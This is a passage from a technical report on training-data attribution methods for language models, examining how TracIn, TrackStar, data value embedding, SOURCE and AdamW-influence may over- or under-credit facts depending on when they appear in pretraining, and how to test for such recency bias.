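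Under decay, learning-rate weights reduce the advantage of late facts, particularly among facts injected near the end of the run. In the original example, facts injected at 40% and 60% of the run would score 1.8 and 2.175. The scores therefore rise quickly with injection time at first and then flatten. With equal weights, the four facts would score 2.0, 2.75, 3.5 and 4.25, rising steadily.

Garima and colleagues found that TracIn identified mislabelled images about as well with equal weights as with learning-rate weights, and they took this as support for ignoring the learning rate. But they trained their model for 270 passes over the images, so the result does not show that ignoring the learning rate is harmless when each document appears once.

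Checkpoints saved between two injections favour the later fact if a fact's gradient shrinks after the model trains on it. Checkpoints saved after both injections favour whichever fact the model has forgotten more, usually the earlier one. Adding checkpoints does not remove either bias, because it only changes how much weight each period of training gets.

In the experiment with handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did. Garima and colleagues explain that the loss flattens late in training, which leaves small gradients, so they recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling fast. In pretraining, most of those periods come early, so the chosen checkpoints would often predate both injections. They would add about the same amount to both scores, which would reduce the tilt.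 But they would also contain little evidence of what the model learned from either fact.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that using only selected checkpoints may make TracInCP less accurate. But using more checkpoints does not always help. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) found that TracIn did slightly worse with several checkpoints than with one in a fact-tracing test on a fine-tuned language model. One of its retrieval scores fell from 0.166 to 0.160, a difference small enough to be noise.

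### How much a gradient shrinks after exposure

The example assumed that the gradient product falls to a quarter of its original value. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct answer is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer, so the size of the token's gradient is roughly proportional to $1-p$. If training on a passage raises $p$ from almost zero to one half in both the passage and the query, each gradient halves and their product falls to about a quarter.

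A single exposure in pretraining usually has a much smaller effect. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, one exposure made a document's tokens about 2% more probable at the end of the run. If $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the product falls only to 0.96, and the late fact in the example scores 3% higher than the early one. With an effect five times as large, the product falls to 0.81 and the late fact scores about 13% higher.

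The large tilt in the example therefore occurs only if the model has learned the fact well, perhaps from many copies. Shrinking gradients could cause an almost undetectable tilt in a test that shows the model each fact once, and a serious tilt in a test that shows each fact fifty times.

No published experiment appears to have measured recency bias in TracIn directly, by comparing its scores with the real effects of facts injected at different times. The tilt is a prediction from the formula. There is better evidence that gradients shrink as a model learns, which researchers call saturation:

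- *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) tested gradient-based methods on a fine-tuned model. Its analysis suggests that saturation is an important reason for their poor performance.
- Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, applied TracIn within separate rounds of reinforcement learning. As learning neared convergence, the scores of most examples settled close to zero and noise dominated them.

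In Hu and colleagues' setting, each score covers only the examples used in the current round, so shrinking gradients lower the scores of late examples. In TracInCP, the shrinkage lowers the scores of early examples instead, because more of the checkpoints come after the model has seen them. Saturation is therefore evidence of recency bias only if the scoring formula is also known.

Deng and colleagues measured the accuracy of attribution scores at each training step for methods that follow the whole run. One of their results is also relevant to TracIn, which shares those methods' assumption of plain gradient descent. In a small digit classifier trained with AdamW, this assumption accounted for a larger share of the error towards the end of training and at lower learning rates. TracIn's scores for facts injected late in a learning-rate decay may therefore be unreliable for a reason unrelated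 to forgetting.

### Scoring with the final checkpoint alone

Computing gradients for every document at several checkpoints is slow, and many models come with only their final parameters. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use just the last checkpoint. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses only the last checkpoint in its experiments.

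If the learning rate ends at zero, the original formula gives the final checkpoint no weight, so scoring with that checkpoint alone would give every document a score of zero. In practice, researchers set the weight to 1 instead, as in *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026), where scoring 5,148 driving scenarios took 46 minutes on one graphics card.

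Using only the final checkpoint removes the bias from checkpoints saved between two injections, because the model has seen every fact by then. In the original example, both facts score 0.25. But if the model has forgotten more of the early fact, that fact's gradient is larger and its score is higher. In the table's version with forgetting, the early fact scores four times as high as the late one, although less of it remains in the model. With raw gradients, scoring from the final checkpoint can therefore favor early facts over recent ones.

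The result could differ for facts that recur throughout training. A common fact learned early stays well known, so its gradients at the final checkpoint may be small, which would lower the scores of the documents the model first learned it from. So the same method can err in opposite directions on an injected fact that appears once and a real fact learned equally early.

The effect also depends on how researchers summarise the scores. At a single checkpoint, the length of the query's gradient multiplies every document's score by the same amount, so the documents' ranking depends only on the lengths and directions of their own gradients. If researchers average raw scores over many facts, a fact that the model answers well gets lower scores because its query has a small gradient. With several checkpoints, the length of the query's gradient can also affect rankings, because it gives more weight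 to checkpoints at which the model answered poorly.

### Normalising the gradients

A common correction is to divide each gradient by its length, so that the score depends only on the angle between the two gradients. This is mainly meant to stop documents with unusually large gradients from scoring highly for every query. It also reduces what the survey calls the *low-loss penalty*, the tendency of gradient methods to give low scores to examples that the model predicts confidently.

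If exposure shrinks the gradients without changing their direction, normalisation removes the tilt completely. In the original example, the product would then be the same before and after exposure, and both facts would have the same sum. The scored profile would be flat, which is correct only if the real profile is also flat.

Normalisation works less well when the model learns one part of a passage and not the rest. A document's gradient is the sum of the gradients for all its tokens. Suppose the token that states the fact contributes a length of 1 in the query's direction, and the other tokens contribute a length of 3 at right angles to it. The cosine of the angle between the document's gradient and the query's is

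$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+3^2}}\approx 0.32$$

If learning the fact halves the first part and leaves the rest unchanged, the cosine falls to

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+3^2}}\approx 0.16$$

This is about 52% of its earlier value. In the example, the late fact would then score 1.4 times as high as the early one, compared with 1.9 times for raw gradients. If the model had memorised the whole passage equally well, both parts would have shrunk together and the cosine would not have changed. The tilt after normalisation may therefore differ between facts learned from exact repetition and facts learned from paraphrases.

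Normalisation also removes real differences in gradient size. An example with a larger gradient usually moves the parameters further, as the survey points out. If facts injected early had larger gradients when the model trained on them, a normalised score does not reflect that.

### TrackStar: scoring a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues combined several of these corrections in TrackStar, the method whose results on real facts the background compared with word matching. They designed it to search an entire pretraining corpus. It represents each text by a corrected gradient at the final checkpoint, which takes five steps to compute:

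1. Add up the loss gradients of the text's tokens, for all parameters except the token embeddings. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
2. Divide each entry by the typical size of the gradient for that parameter, which the optimiser has already estimated. This stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating.
3. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the products between gradients.
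4. Reduce the weight of directions that many texts share. The correction draws partly on the queries themselves, so wording common to all the questions counts for less.
5. Divide the result by its length.

The score is the product of the document's and the query's corrected gradients. Since the documents' gradients do not depend on the query, researchers can compute them once and store them. For the 365 million documents in C4, a collection of web text, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

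Normalisation greatly improved retrieval when Chang and colleagues searched all of C4 with an 8-billion-parameter model. With neither normalisation nor the correction for shared directions, the search put a document stating the fact in its top ten for only 1.5% of queries. Normalisation raised this to 39.3%, and the full method reached 51.5%. Without normalisation, the search often returned long, irrelevant documents, which tend to have large gradients.

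Comparing facts that the model answered correctly with those it answered incorrectly gives some evidence about saturation. For each query, Chang and colleagues found the highest-ranked Wikipedia sentence that stated the fact and recorded one divided by its rank, so a sentence in first place scores 1 and a sentence in tenth place scores 0.1. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Difference for correct answers |
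|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | 0.055 | 0.086 | −36% |
| Normalised gradients | 0.258 | 0.286 | −10% |
| TrackStar | 0.358 | 0.379 | −6% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.611 | 0.641 | −5% |
| Word matching | 0.591 | 0.593 | 0% |

Raw gradients did much worse on facts the model already knew, as expected from saturation, and normalisation removed most of the gap. TrackStar's remaining gap is about as large as the gap for Gecko, which does not use the trained model, so this gap may come from the facts themselves.

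Chang and colleagues still suspect some saturation. For the most common facts, TrackStar retrieved fewer documents that stated the fact. They suggest the model learned these facts early and the gradients for them had become small by the end of training. But they also point to ambiguous queries in this group, such as one asking which country "City" is in.

None of TrackStar's corrections uses the step at which the model saw a document, so its scores should vary fairly little with that step, except for the part of the saturation effect that normalisation cannot remove.

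The published evaluation was not designed to test this. The models trained on C4 twice, so every document appeared once in each half of the run. The learning rate followed an inverse-square-root schedule and fell by only about 30% during the second pass, so early and late documents in that pass would differ much less in learning rate than under linear decay to zero.

### Subtracting what the model already knew

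Another correction accounts for how well a model already handles an example before training on it. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models and traced false statements in their output to the examples that had taught them. They averaged each example's score over checkpoints from successive passes through the data, then subtracted its score at the base model. Across their tests, a responsible example outranked one that was not responsible about 92% of the time on average.

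In fine-tuning with several passes, every checkpoint in the average comes after the model has seen all the examples, so position has little effect. Applying the same correction to single-pass pretraining would bring the tilt back. If the checkpoint at 10% is the base model in the original hypothetical example, the average product over the other four checkpoints is 0.25 for the early fact and 0.8125 for the late one. Subtracting the base score of 1 gives −0.75 and −0.1875, which leaves the gap between the two facts unchanged because matched facts have the same base score.

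The negative scores also suggest that the example's assumption about gradients does not always hold. If the products for responsible examples shrank during training while the others stayed the same, subtracting the base score would put the responsible examples at the bottom of the ranking, but Wu and colleagues found them near the top. This is only indirect evidence because their full method also uses contrasting scores, but it makes the row with a rising gradient product a realistic possibility.

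For an injection test, it would be better to use the last checkpoint before each fact's own injection as the base and average only over the checkpoints after it. In the hypothetical example, both facts would then get −0.75, which removes the bias caused by checkpoints saved between the two injections. Forgetting would still make the scores differ, because the early fact's product recovers over the checkpoints that follow.

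## Scoring by following the whole training run

Checkpoint sums ignore the later training that can erode a fact's effect. The unrolled formula accounts for it by multiplying by one factor $I-\eta_tH_t$ for each remaining update, but for a model with 100 million parameters, each Hessian $H_t$ has $10^{16}$ entries. Bae and colleagues reported in 2024 that exact unrolling had been applied only to models with up to about 300,000 parameters. Three newer methods approximate the product well enough to use on language models. They differ in what researchers must save during training and in how they treat facts seen early and late in training.

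### Working backwards from the last step

Wang and colleagues call their method data value embedding. It replaces the Hessian at each step with an average built from that batch's own gradients. Writing $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of example $z$ at step $t$, the approximation is

$$H_t \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_t} g_t(z)\,g_t(z)^{\top}$$

Each later example then shrinks an earlier change along the direction of its own gradient and leaves other directions alone.

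The calculation starts at the last step and moves backwards. It keeps a running matrix $M_s$, which describes what the training after step $s$ removes:

$$v_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,(I-M_s)\,g_s(z), \qquad M_{s-1}=M_s+\sum_{z\in\mathcal{B}_s} v_s(z)\,g_s(z)^{\top}$$

At the last step $M$ is zero, because no training follows. The vector $v_s(z)$ is the example's embedding, an estimate of how the final parameters would differ without that example. The score is the dot product of this embedding and the query's gradient at the final model, so researchers can compute the embeddings once and score any later query with little extra computation.

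The method needs each example's gradient at the step when the model saw it. Ordinary training computes only the batch average, so researchers have to modify the training code, although they can assemble the individual gradients from quantities training already calculates. Wang and colleagues compressed each gradient to 1,024 numbers per layer and treated the layers as independent. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes. Storage grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the whole Pile would need about 17 terabytes. Computing the embeddings from saved gradients was about 16 times as fast as an efficient version of influence functions, which must rerun all the training data through the final model.

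The backward calculation can also start from an intermediate checkpoint. It then estimates an example's effect on the model at that point, which lets researchers trace how the effect changes as training continues.

### Splitting the run into segments

SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, needs only a handful of checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature $h$, a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$ preserves this share of any change made before it:

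$$e^{-\bar\eta K h}$$

An example seen at a random step inside the segment keeps, on average, this share of its initial effect until the segment ends:

$$\frac{1-e^{-\bar\eta K h}}{\bar\eta K h}$$

SOURCE multiplies the average effect within the example's own segment by the share that survives each later segment. Researchers therefore need to know which segment an example appeared in, but not the exact step. In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments. With this setup, SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as influence functions with the same Hessian approximation, or three times if researchers first average the parameters within each segment.

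The drawback is that identical texts get the same score wherever they appear in a segment. The table shows the one-direction example with three equal segments, linear decay and $a=25$, assuming that a passage's gradient never changes.

| Position in run | Real final effect | SOURCE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 80% | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.090 |
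| 98% | 0.020 | 0.090 |

In this simple model, SOURCE gets the average effect in each third of the run exactly right. But a fact injected at 80% has six times the real effect of one injected at 98%, and SOURCE gives both the same score. Comparing those two positions would show a sixfold recency bias. More segments would reduce the problem, especially near the end of a decay to zero, where the learning rate changes by a large factor within a few steps. With only one segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence function.

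Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE in two situations that break the assumptions of influence functions. In one, they stopped training after three passes through the data. In the other, they trained a model on one dataset and then another, and asked how examples from the first affected the final model. They compared predictions from the scores with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data, and SOURCE did best in both situations. The two-dataset test is encouraging for early facts, because it measures what survives a later stage of training. However, they scored only examples from the first stage, so the test can't show whether early and late scores are on the right scale relative to each other.

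### Following AdamW's own state

Wang and colleagues derived data value embedding for plain gradient descent, but trained their language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps a running average $m$ of past gradients and another, $v$, of their squares. It moves each parameter by an amount proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Removing an example changes both averages, which affects later updates as well as the example's own.

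AdamW-influence, the method of Deng and colleagues, therefore follows a small change in the parameters and in both averages together. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the shares of the old averages that AdamW keeps at each step, and $g_s$ is the batch gradient, removing example $z$ first changes the averages by about

$$\delta m=-(1-\beta_1)\frac{g_s(z)}{B}, \qquad \delta v=-2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\odot\frac{g_s(z)}{B}$$

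where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. At each later step, weight decay shrinks the difference in the parameters. The curvature turns what is left of it into a difference in gradients, which feeds back into both averages.

The backward calculation has the same form as before, but its running matrix is three times as wide, so it takes about three times the memory and compute. Researchers must save the two averages at every step as well as the individual gradients. They also can't compress the gradients with random projections. These mix parameters together, but AdamW rescales each parameter separately. Deng and colleagues kept a random subset of the parameters instead, and for language models they averaged the scores over ten subsets.

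The formula has to match the optimiser used in training. Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier at a learning rate of 0.001 and compared each formula's scores with the results of removing individual images and retraining. With AdamW, the rank correlation was 0.205 for AdamW-influence and 0.075 for the plain formula. With plain gradient descent, it was 0.047 for AdamW-influence and 0.707 for the plain formula. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) found a similar mismatch for Data Shapley, which averages an example's contribution over different combinations of the other examples. Scores that assumed plain gradient descent had a correlation of only about 0.11 with the true contributions under Adam.

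### A high start, a long low stretch and a gradual rise

Wang and colleagues used data value embedding to plot average influence across the whole Pythia-410M run, with the loss on held-out Pile text as the query. Scores were very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, then rose gradually towards the end. GPT-2 trained from scratch on two datasets showed the same three phases.

They explain the high start by the large gradients in the first 2,000 steps, which cause large changes. Later gradients are much smaller, so in this approximation they erase only part of those changes. Examples from those first steps lost much of their influence as training continued but still ended with more influence than later ones. Examples from the low stretch started lower and eventually fell below those that came after them.

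This curve would not show the true timing profile even if every estimate were perfect, because Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate. The rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps and then followed a cosine decay, so it was low at both ends of the run, where the curve is high. At step 20, the rate was 1% of its peak, and the division raised the score a hundredfold compared with a step at the peak.

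The learning rate has to be multiplied back in to recover the estimated effect. The table shows the result for invented scores that rise by a factor of 2.5, under two common versions of cosine decay with a peak rate of 1.

| Position after warmup | Score divided by learning rate | Effect, decay to a tenth of peak | Effect, decay to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
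| 70% | 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The late rise becomes a late fall under both schedules. The divided score would have to rise 6.7-fold between 30% and 90% of the way through training for examples at those two points to have equal effect if the learning rate decays to a tenth, or 32-fold if it decays to zero.

Some late rise in the divided scores is also almost inevitable, because the approximate Hessian has no negative curvature and so, with small enough steps, later training can only shrink a change. In the one-direction example with linear decay, dividing by the learning rate leaves only the surviving share, $e^{-ar^2/2}$, which rises until the end of the run for every positive $a$. This includes $a=1$, where the training example seen first has the largest effect.

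However, the scores did not rise at the end when Wang and colleagues continued training an already trained GPT-2 on the Pile, possibly because the gradients were already small, so later training erased little of any example's effect. The scores did rise at the end when they continued training on WikiText-103, a small dataset, for three passes. They suspect that overfitting caused this rise.

A measure that includes the learning rate gives a different picture of the late part of the run. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far each example's update moved a model towards its own final parameters. For Pythia 1.4B, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Smaller steps explain only part of the decline, because more updates also moved the model away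 from its final parameters. At most around 1% did so for most of the run before about step 70,000, compared with 8–10% near the end. An update can move the model towards its final parameters without helping it answer a particular question, so this peak can't replace a timing profile for facts.

### Redundancy and forgetting

Wang and colleagues attribute the low stretch to similar later data, which makes earlier examples redundant. They distinguish this from forgetting, in which later training removes the content from the model.

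The formula cannot distinguish a later text that repeats an early passage from one that contradicts it. A later example with gradient $g$ enters the calculation through the product $g\,g^{\top}$, which is the same for $g$ and $-g$. A contradicting text has the opposite gradient, so it reduces the passage's score just as much as a repeating one. If the final model still answers correctly, repetition is the more likely explanation for the reduced score.

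The Pythia profile comes from measuring ordinary documents against ordinary text, which often repeats the same information. A fact injected only once has no later copies, so its low stretch may be shallower than the one in that profile.

In one case, timing changed which document ranked first. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on WikiText-103 for three passes and used a training passage about a military video game as the query. The passage itself scored highest after the second and third passes, but a text about war history ranked above it after the first. They explain that the passage had fallen in the low stretch of that pass. An injection test would count this as a miss, but the ranking could be correct if the passage had lost most of its effect.

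Wang and colleagues also checked whether the choice of data matters most in the phases with high scores. During chosen periods of training, they drew twice as many candidates as each batch needed and kept those whose gradients best matched the gradient on validation text. Selecting in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout. Selecting only in the early phase gave about half of the full improvement.

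This is better evidence about late data than the profile itself, because the selected batches changed the model at its real learning rate. It is less clear how much each late step contributed, because the reported durations conflict. Wang and colleagues say that skipping the middle cut the extra compute more than fivefold, which implies a run of fewer than 22,500 steps. The first 2,000 steps would then be at least about 9% of the run, but Wang and colleagues put the early phase at less than 4%. The gain from selection depends on how much the candidates differ at that time as well as on their average influence.

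### Accuracy by learning rate and remaining run length

To test how well both formulas rank examples, Deng and colleagues removed individual examples from real runs and repeated the training. Their plain formula is the efficient version that Wang and colleagues introduced, so the results also show how data value embedding performs on models trained with AdamW. The table gives each formula's rank correlation with the true leave-one-out effects.

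| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| Small digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

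AdamW-influence did better in every row, and both formulas did better at lower learning rates. But these runs were very short. The GPT-2 runs in the table took 48 steps (three passes over 512 sequences in batches of 32). In a version with longer sequences, doubling the number of sequences took the run from 48 steps to 96. This cut AdamW-influence's correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001.

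Pretraining runs have thousands of times as many steps, often at higher learning rates, so these correlations may not hold there. Larger batches should help somewhat, because removing one example from a large batch changes the parameters less, and the formulas are most accurate for small changes.

The error also grows with the number of remaining steps, because each later update adds to it. Deng and colleagues tested the digit classifier and a second small image model, comparing scores with real effects among examples from the same batch. The correlation rose towards the end of training at all three learning rates tested, and for AdamW-influence it was nearly perfect in the last steps.

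Wang and colleagues' own tests were easier in this respect. In their single-pass removal tests on image models, they removed each example only from the last pass. For a small convolutional network trained for ten passes, the rank correlation was 0.818. It fell to 0.682 when they removed the example from all ten passes, though doing so also changes the training more.

Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. In their two image models, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the measured error. If this holds for language models, researchers could use the estimates to find early facts whose scores are too uncertain to interpret.

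### Unreliable early scores without an average tilt

The comparisons within a batch show that early scores are less accurate, but not whether they are too low. If a method doubled every score in the last tenth of the run, the ranking within each batch would stay the same.

Errors can also average out and still change the outcome of a test. Suppose that every injected fact has a real effect of 3. The errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and their standard deviation is 3 for early facts and 0.5 for late ones. Both groups then have an average score of 3, so there is no recency bias. The share of facts that reaches the top ten depends on the score needed to get there:

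| Score needed for the top ten | Early facts that reach it | Late facts that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 98% |
| 4 | 37% | 2% |

Noise makes the method look worse on early facts if their sources are strong enough to reach the top ten on their real effects, and better if the sources are too weak. Unrelated early documents also have noisy scores, and among millions of them, some will score highly by chance and push the sources of both early and late facts down the ranking.

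The scores may also have a real bias toward early or late training. Data value embedding ignores weight decay, so it overestimates how long early effects last. All three methods also approximate the Hessian in a way that rules out negative curvature, so they underestimate early effects that later training amplifies. Nobody has measured the net effect of these errors over a full pretraining run.

### Choosing a method by what was saved

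| Saved from the run | Suitable methods | Use of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Every batch, with each example's gradient and AdamW's averages | AdamW-influence | Exact step |
| Every batch, with each example's gradient only | Data value embedding | Exact step, but assumes plain gradient descent |
| Several checkpoints and the training order | SOURCE | Segment only |
| Only the final model | Influence functions or TrackStar | None |

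For a model trained with AdamW, AdamW-influence is the best choice for following every batch if there is enough memory to run it. Researchers who saved the training order but not the gradients can replay the run from the last checkpoint before an injection, if their software reproduces the run exactly. Replaying takes little compute for a fact injected near the end of training, and the estimates are also most accurate there. For a fact injected early, replaying takes nearly as much compute as retraining, so it may be better to retrain without the fact and measure its effect directly.

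When several checkpoints are available, SOURCE should have a segment boundary wherever the data changes or the learning rate falls quickly. Alternatively, Wang and colleagues suggest running data value embedding as if there were only one update between checkpoints and taking each example's gradient from the next checkpoint. This ignores any effect that documents in the same interval have on one another.

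Checkpoint spacing matters most early in training. Nishida and colleagues compared their own checkpoint approximation with exact values for Pythia 70M, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The rank correlation was 0.59 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 0.81 just after step 10,000, and 0.95 just after step 100,000. They measured progress towards the final parameters rather than the effect on a query, but any method that treats the model as fixed between checkpoints is also less accurate while the parameters are changing fast.

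**Only the final model.** Influence functions and TrackStar can still find likely sources, but they cannot take timing into account.

When a test includes early facts, researchers should first check the chosen method against retraining on a small model. Matlin and colleagues recommend this check for estimates that follow the optimiser, because a prediction may fail when the estimate is wrong, even if the hypothesis about the data is right. The small run should use the same learning-rate schedule and as many steps as the budget allows, since the method's accuracy after 50 steps is a poor guide to its accuracy after 50,000.

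## Testing an attribution method for recency bias

A test for recency bias must measure both how much each fact affects the final model and how highly the attribution method scores the fact's source. A record of which documents the model learned each fact from provides neither measurement. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies attribution for models of tabular data, compares scores with the recorded origin of each training task and, separately, with the effect of removing tasks and retraining.

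### The procedure

1. Write several hundred invented facts in the same format, with similar length and difficulty, each about a different subject. Divide the run into windows and choose each fact's window at random. Otherwise the easier facts could end up late, and the profile would partly reflect difficulty.
2. Give every fact the same number of copies, separated by the same number of steps.
3. Keep some of the facts out of training, as *Hubble* did by randomly giving some texts zero copies. The model's answers about these facts show how well it can guess.
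4. Train one model with the injected documents and one without them, keeping the rest of the data in the same order. The difference between the two models in the log probability of each answer, averaged by window, is the true timing profile.
5. Apply the attribution method to the model that saw the injected documents. For each fact, use one query and add up the scores of all copies of its document. The averages by window form the scored timing profile.
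6. Put the two profiles on one scale and compare them.

The number of copies has to stay fixed because an extra copy may have more effect at one point in the run than at another. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that validation loss started to rise after fewer repetitions when the learning rate began to decay earlier, and that data could be repeated the most times without this rise when the rate was constant. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) used an algorithm that adjusted the frequency of facts every 1,000 steps to keep the model's knowledge of them close to a target. This is a good way to make sure a model learns the facts, but in a timing test it would make the number of copies depend on when they were injected.

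Training a second model takes a lot of compute, but several experiments can share the same two models. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo 2 1B for 100,000 steps with ten experiments at once, which together changed 1.8% of the training tokens. Their baseline model saw the same data in the same order without the changes. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the experiments, the two models scored 55.2% and 55.5%.

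Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect one another, and the same is true of facts injected in different windows. Bordt and Pawelczyk test for this before the full run. For each experiment, they train an intermediate checkpoint for a few steps with about 1% of the data replaced by that experiment's material, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. The method detected known links between benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. Bordt and Pawelczyk found no significant links between their ten experiments. Such a short test can't rule out interference that builds up over a long run, but it can catch facts that are too similar.

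One of the ten experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of some training texts and later tested whether the noise had left a trace. Traces from late in the run were easier to detect. Bordt and Pawelczyk call this "recency bias", meaning that the model retains more of what it saw recently. This bias is part of what this report calls the true timing profile, so an attribution method should reproduce it.

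The clean run leaves out every copy of every fact, so its results should be close to the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect only if each fact has one copy and the facts don't interfere. Influence functions have a different target, so they may disagree with the clean run even if they are accurate. Comparing attribution methods with each other can't replace a clean run. As Li and colleagues point out, if two methods with the same target disagree, at least one is inaccurate, but the comparison can't show which one.

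### Putting effects and scores on one scale

Real effects are in log probability and scores are in arbitrary units, so each profile has to be divided by its own average. The table shows a hypothetical result.

| Injection point | Real effect | Score | Effect ÷ average | Score ÷ average | Score relative to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.040 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
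| 80% | 0.060 | 24 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.050 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Between the first and last points, the score doubles while the real effect rises by a quarter. The ratio of score to real effect therefore rises from 0.75 to 1.2, which is a 1.6-fold recency bias. Between the 50% and 80% points, there is no recency bias because the score rises in proportion to the real effect.

These ratios make sense only if a score of zero means no effect, but some methods give almost every document a positive score. A simple correction is to subtract the average score that injected documents get for queries about *other* facts. This should be a single average for the whole run, because subtracting a separate one for each window would hide any bonus that the method gives to all late documents.

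To see how far chance could explain the result, researchers can draw facts at random with replacement, recompute the ratio, and repeat this about a thousand times. If the middle 95% of the ratios includes 1, the test has not shown a bias. In a window where the real effect is close to zero, the ratio will be unstable, so reporting the two values separately is better.

### How a careless test rewards recency

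Many tests leave out the true profile and check only whether a method ranks the injected documents above ordinary ones. A method can do well on such a test even if its rankings are based only on when each document appeared in training.

A hypothetical test uses 10,000 documents. One hundred contain injected facts, and the model sees all of these in the last 5% of the training run. The other 9,900 are spread evenly over the whole run. Each document's score is the step at which the model saw it.

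A common measure of success is the AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen injected document scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Here, 95% of the ordinary documents come before the final window, so every injected document outscores them. The remaining 5% share the window with the injected documents, which outscore them half the time:

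$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.975$$

The date-only score looks almost perfect, while a method that recognised the right content, with an AUC of 0.8 at every date, would look much worse.

Measures based on the top of the ranking have the same problem. The final window contains 100 injected documents and about 495 ordinary ones, so 17% are injected, compared with 1% overall. The ten latest documents would include 1.7 injected ones on average, compared with 0.1 in a random ten.

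If the comparison documents all come from the same final window, the date-only score ranks an injected document above an ordinary one half the time, so its AUC falls to 0.5. The 17% is then the share of injected documents in the pool, which a random ranking would also find on average.

Researchers working on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, have already encountered this problem. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight test sets and beat the best published result on each without using a model. One set contrasts Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, which were in the models' training data, with pages about events from 2023 onwards, which were not. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a rule that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3%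 of the training pages, while the best published method, which had access to the model, identified 43.2%.

Narrowing the dates did not fully solve the problem. In another set, the two groups were research papers from consecutive months, and a rule based on single words still did slightly better than the best method. The papers differed in content as well as date because new topics had appeared by the second month. Injected documents can differ from ordinary web pages in the same way, particularly if another language model wrote them. The best comparison documents for a query are therefore other injected documents from the same window, which share both date and style.

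A blind baseline also needs to be scored with the same metric as the main test. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked more recent membership-inference benchmarks and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them. The image set LAION-MI was mostly unaffected when judged by AUC. But a blind baseline from Das and colleagues had already identified 8.9% of that set's training examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%, against 2.5% for the best published method. A minority of documents can be easy to spot even when the AUC is near 0.5, and that minority may fill a top-ten list.

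Late injection is a natural choice because it takes little compute. *DataDignity* (2026) adds 3,537 invented encyclopaedia articles to already trained models through continued pretraining. Methods search only the injected articles for the one that supports an answer, so they gain no advantage from those articles being newer than the original pretraining data, as they would if the search covered both. Because all the articles are added after pretraining, the benchmark can't compare facts injected early with facts injected late.

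That limit applies to any window-matched comparison. Such a comparison, like Deng and colleagues' rankings within a single batch, shows whether a method can pick out the right source among documents of the same age. It cannot show whether the method gives late documents too much credit overall. Testing for that requires the two timing profiles.

### Separating injection time from learning rate

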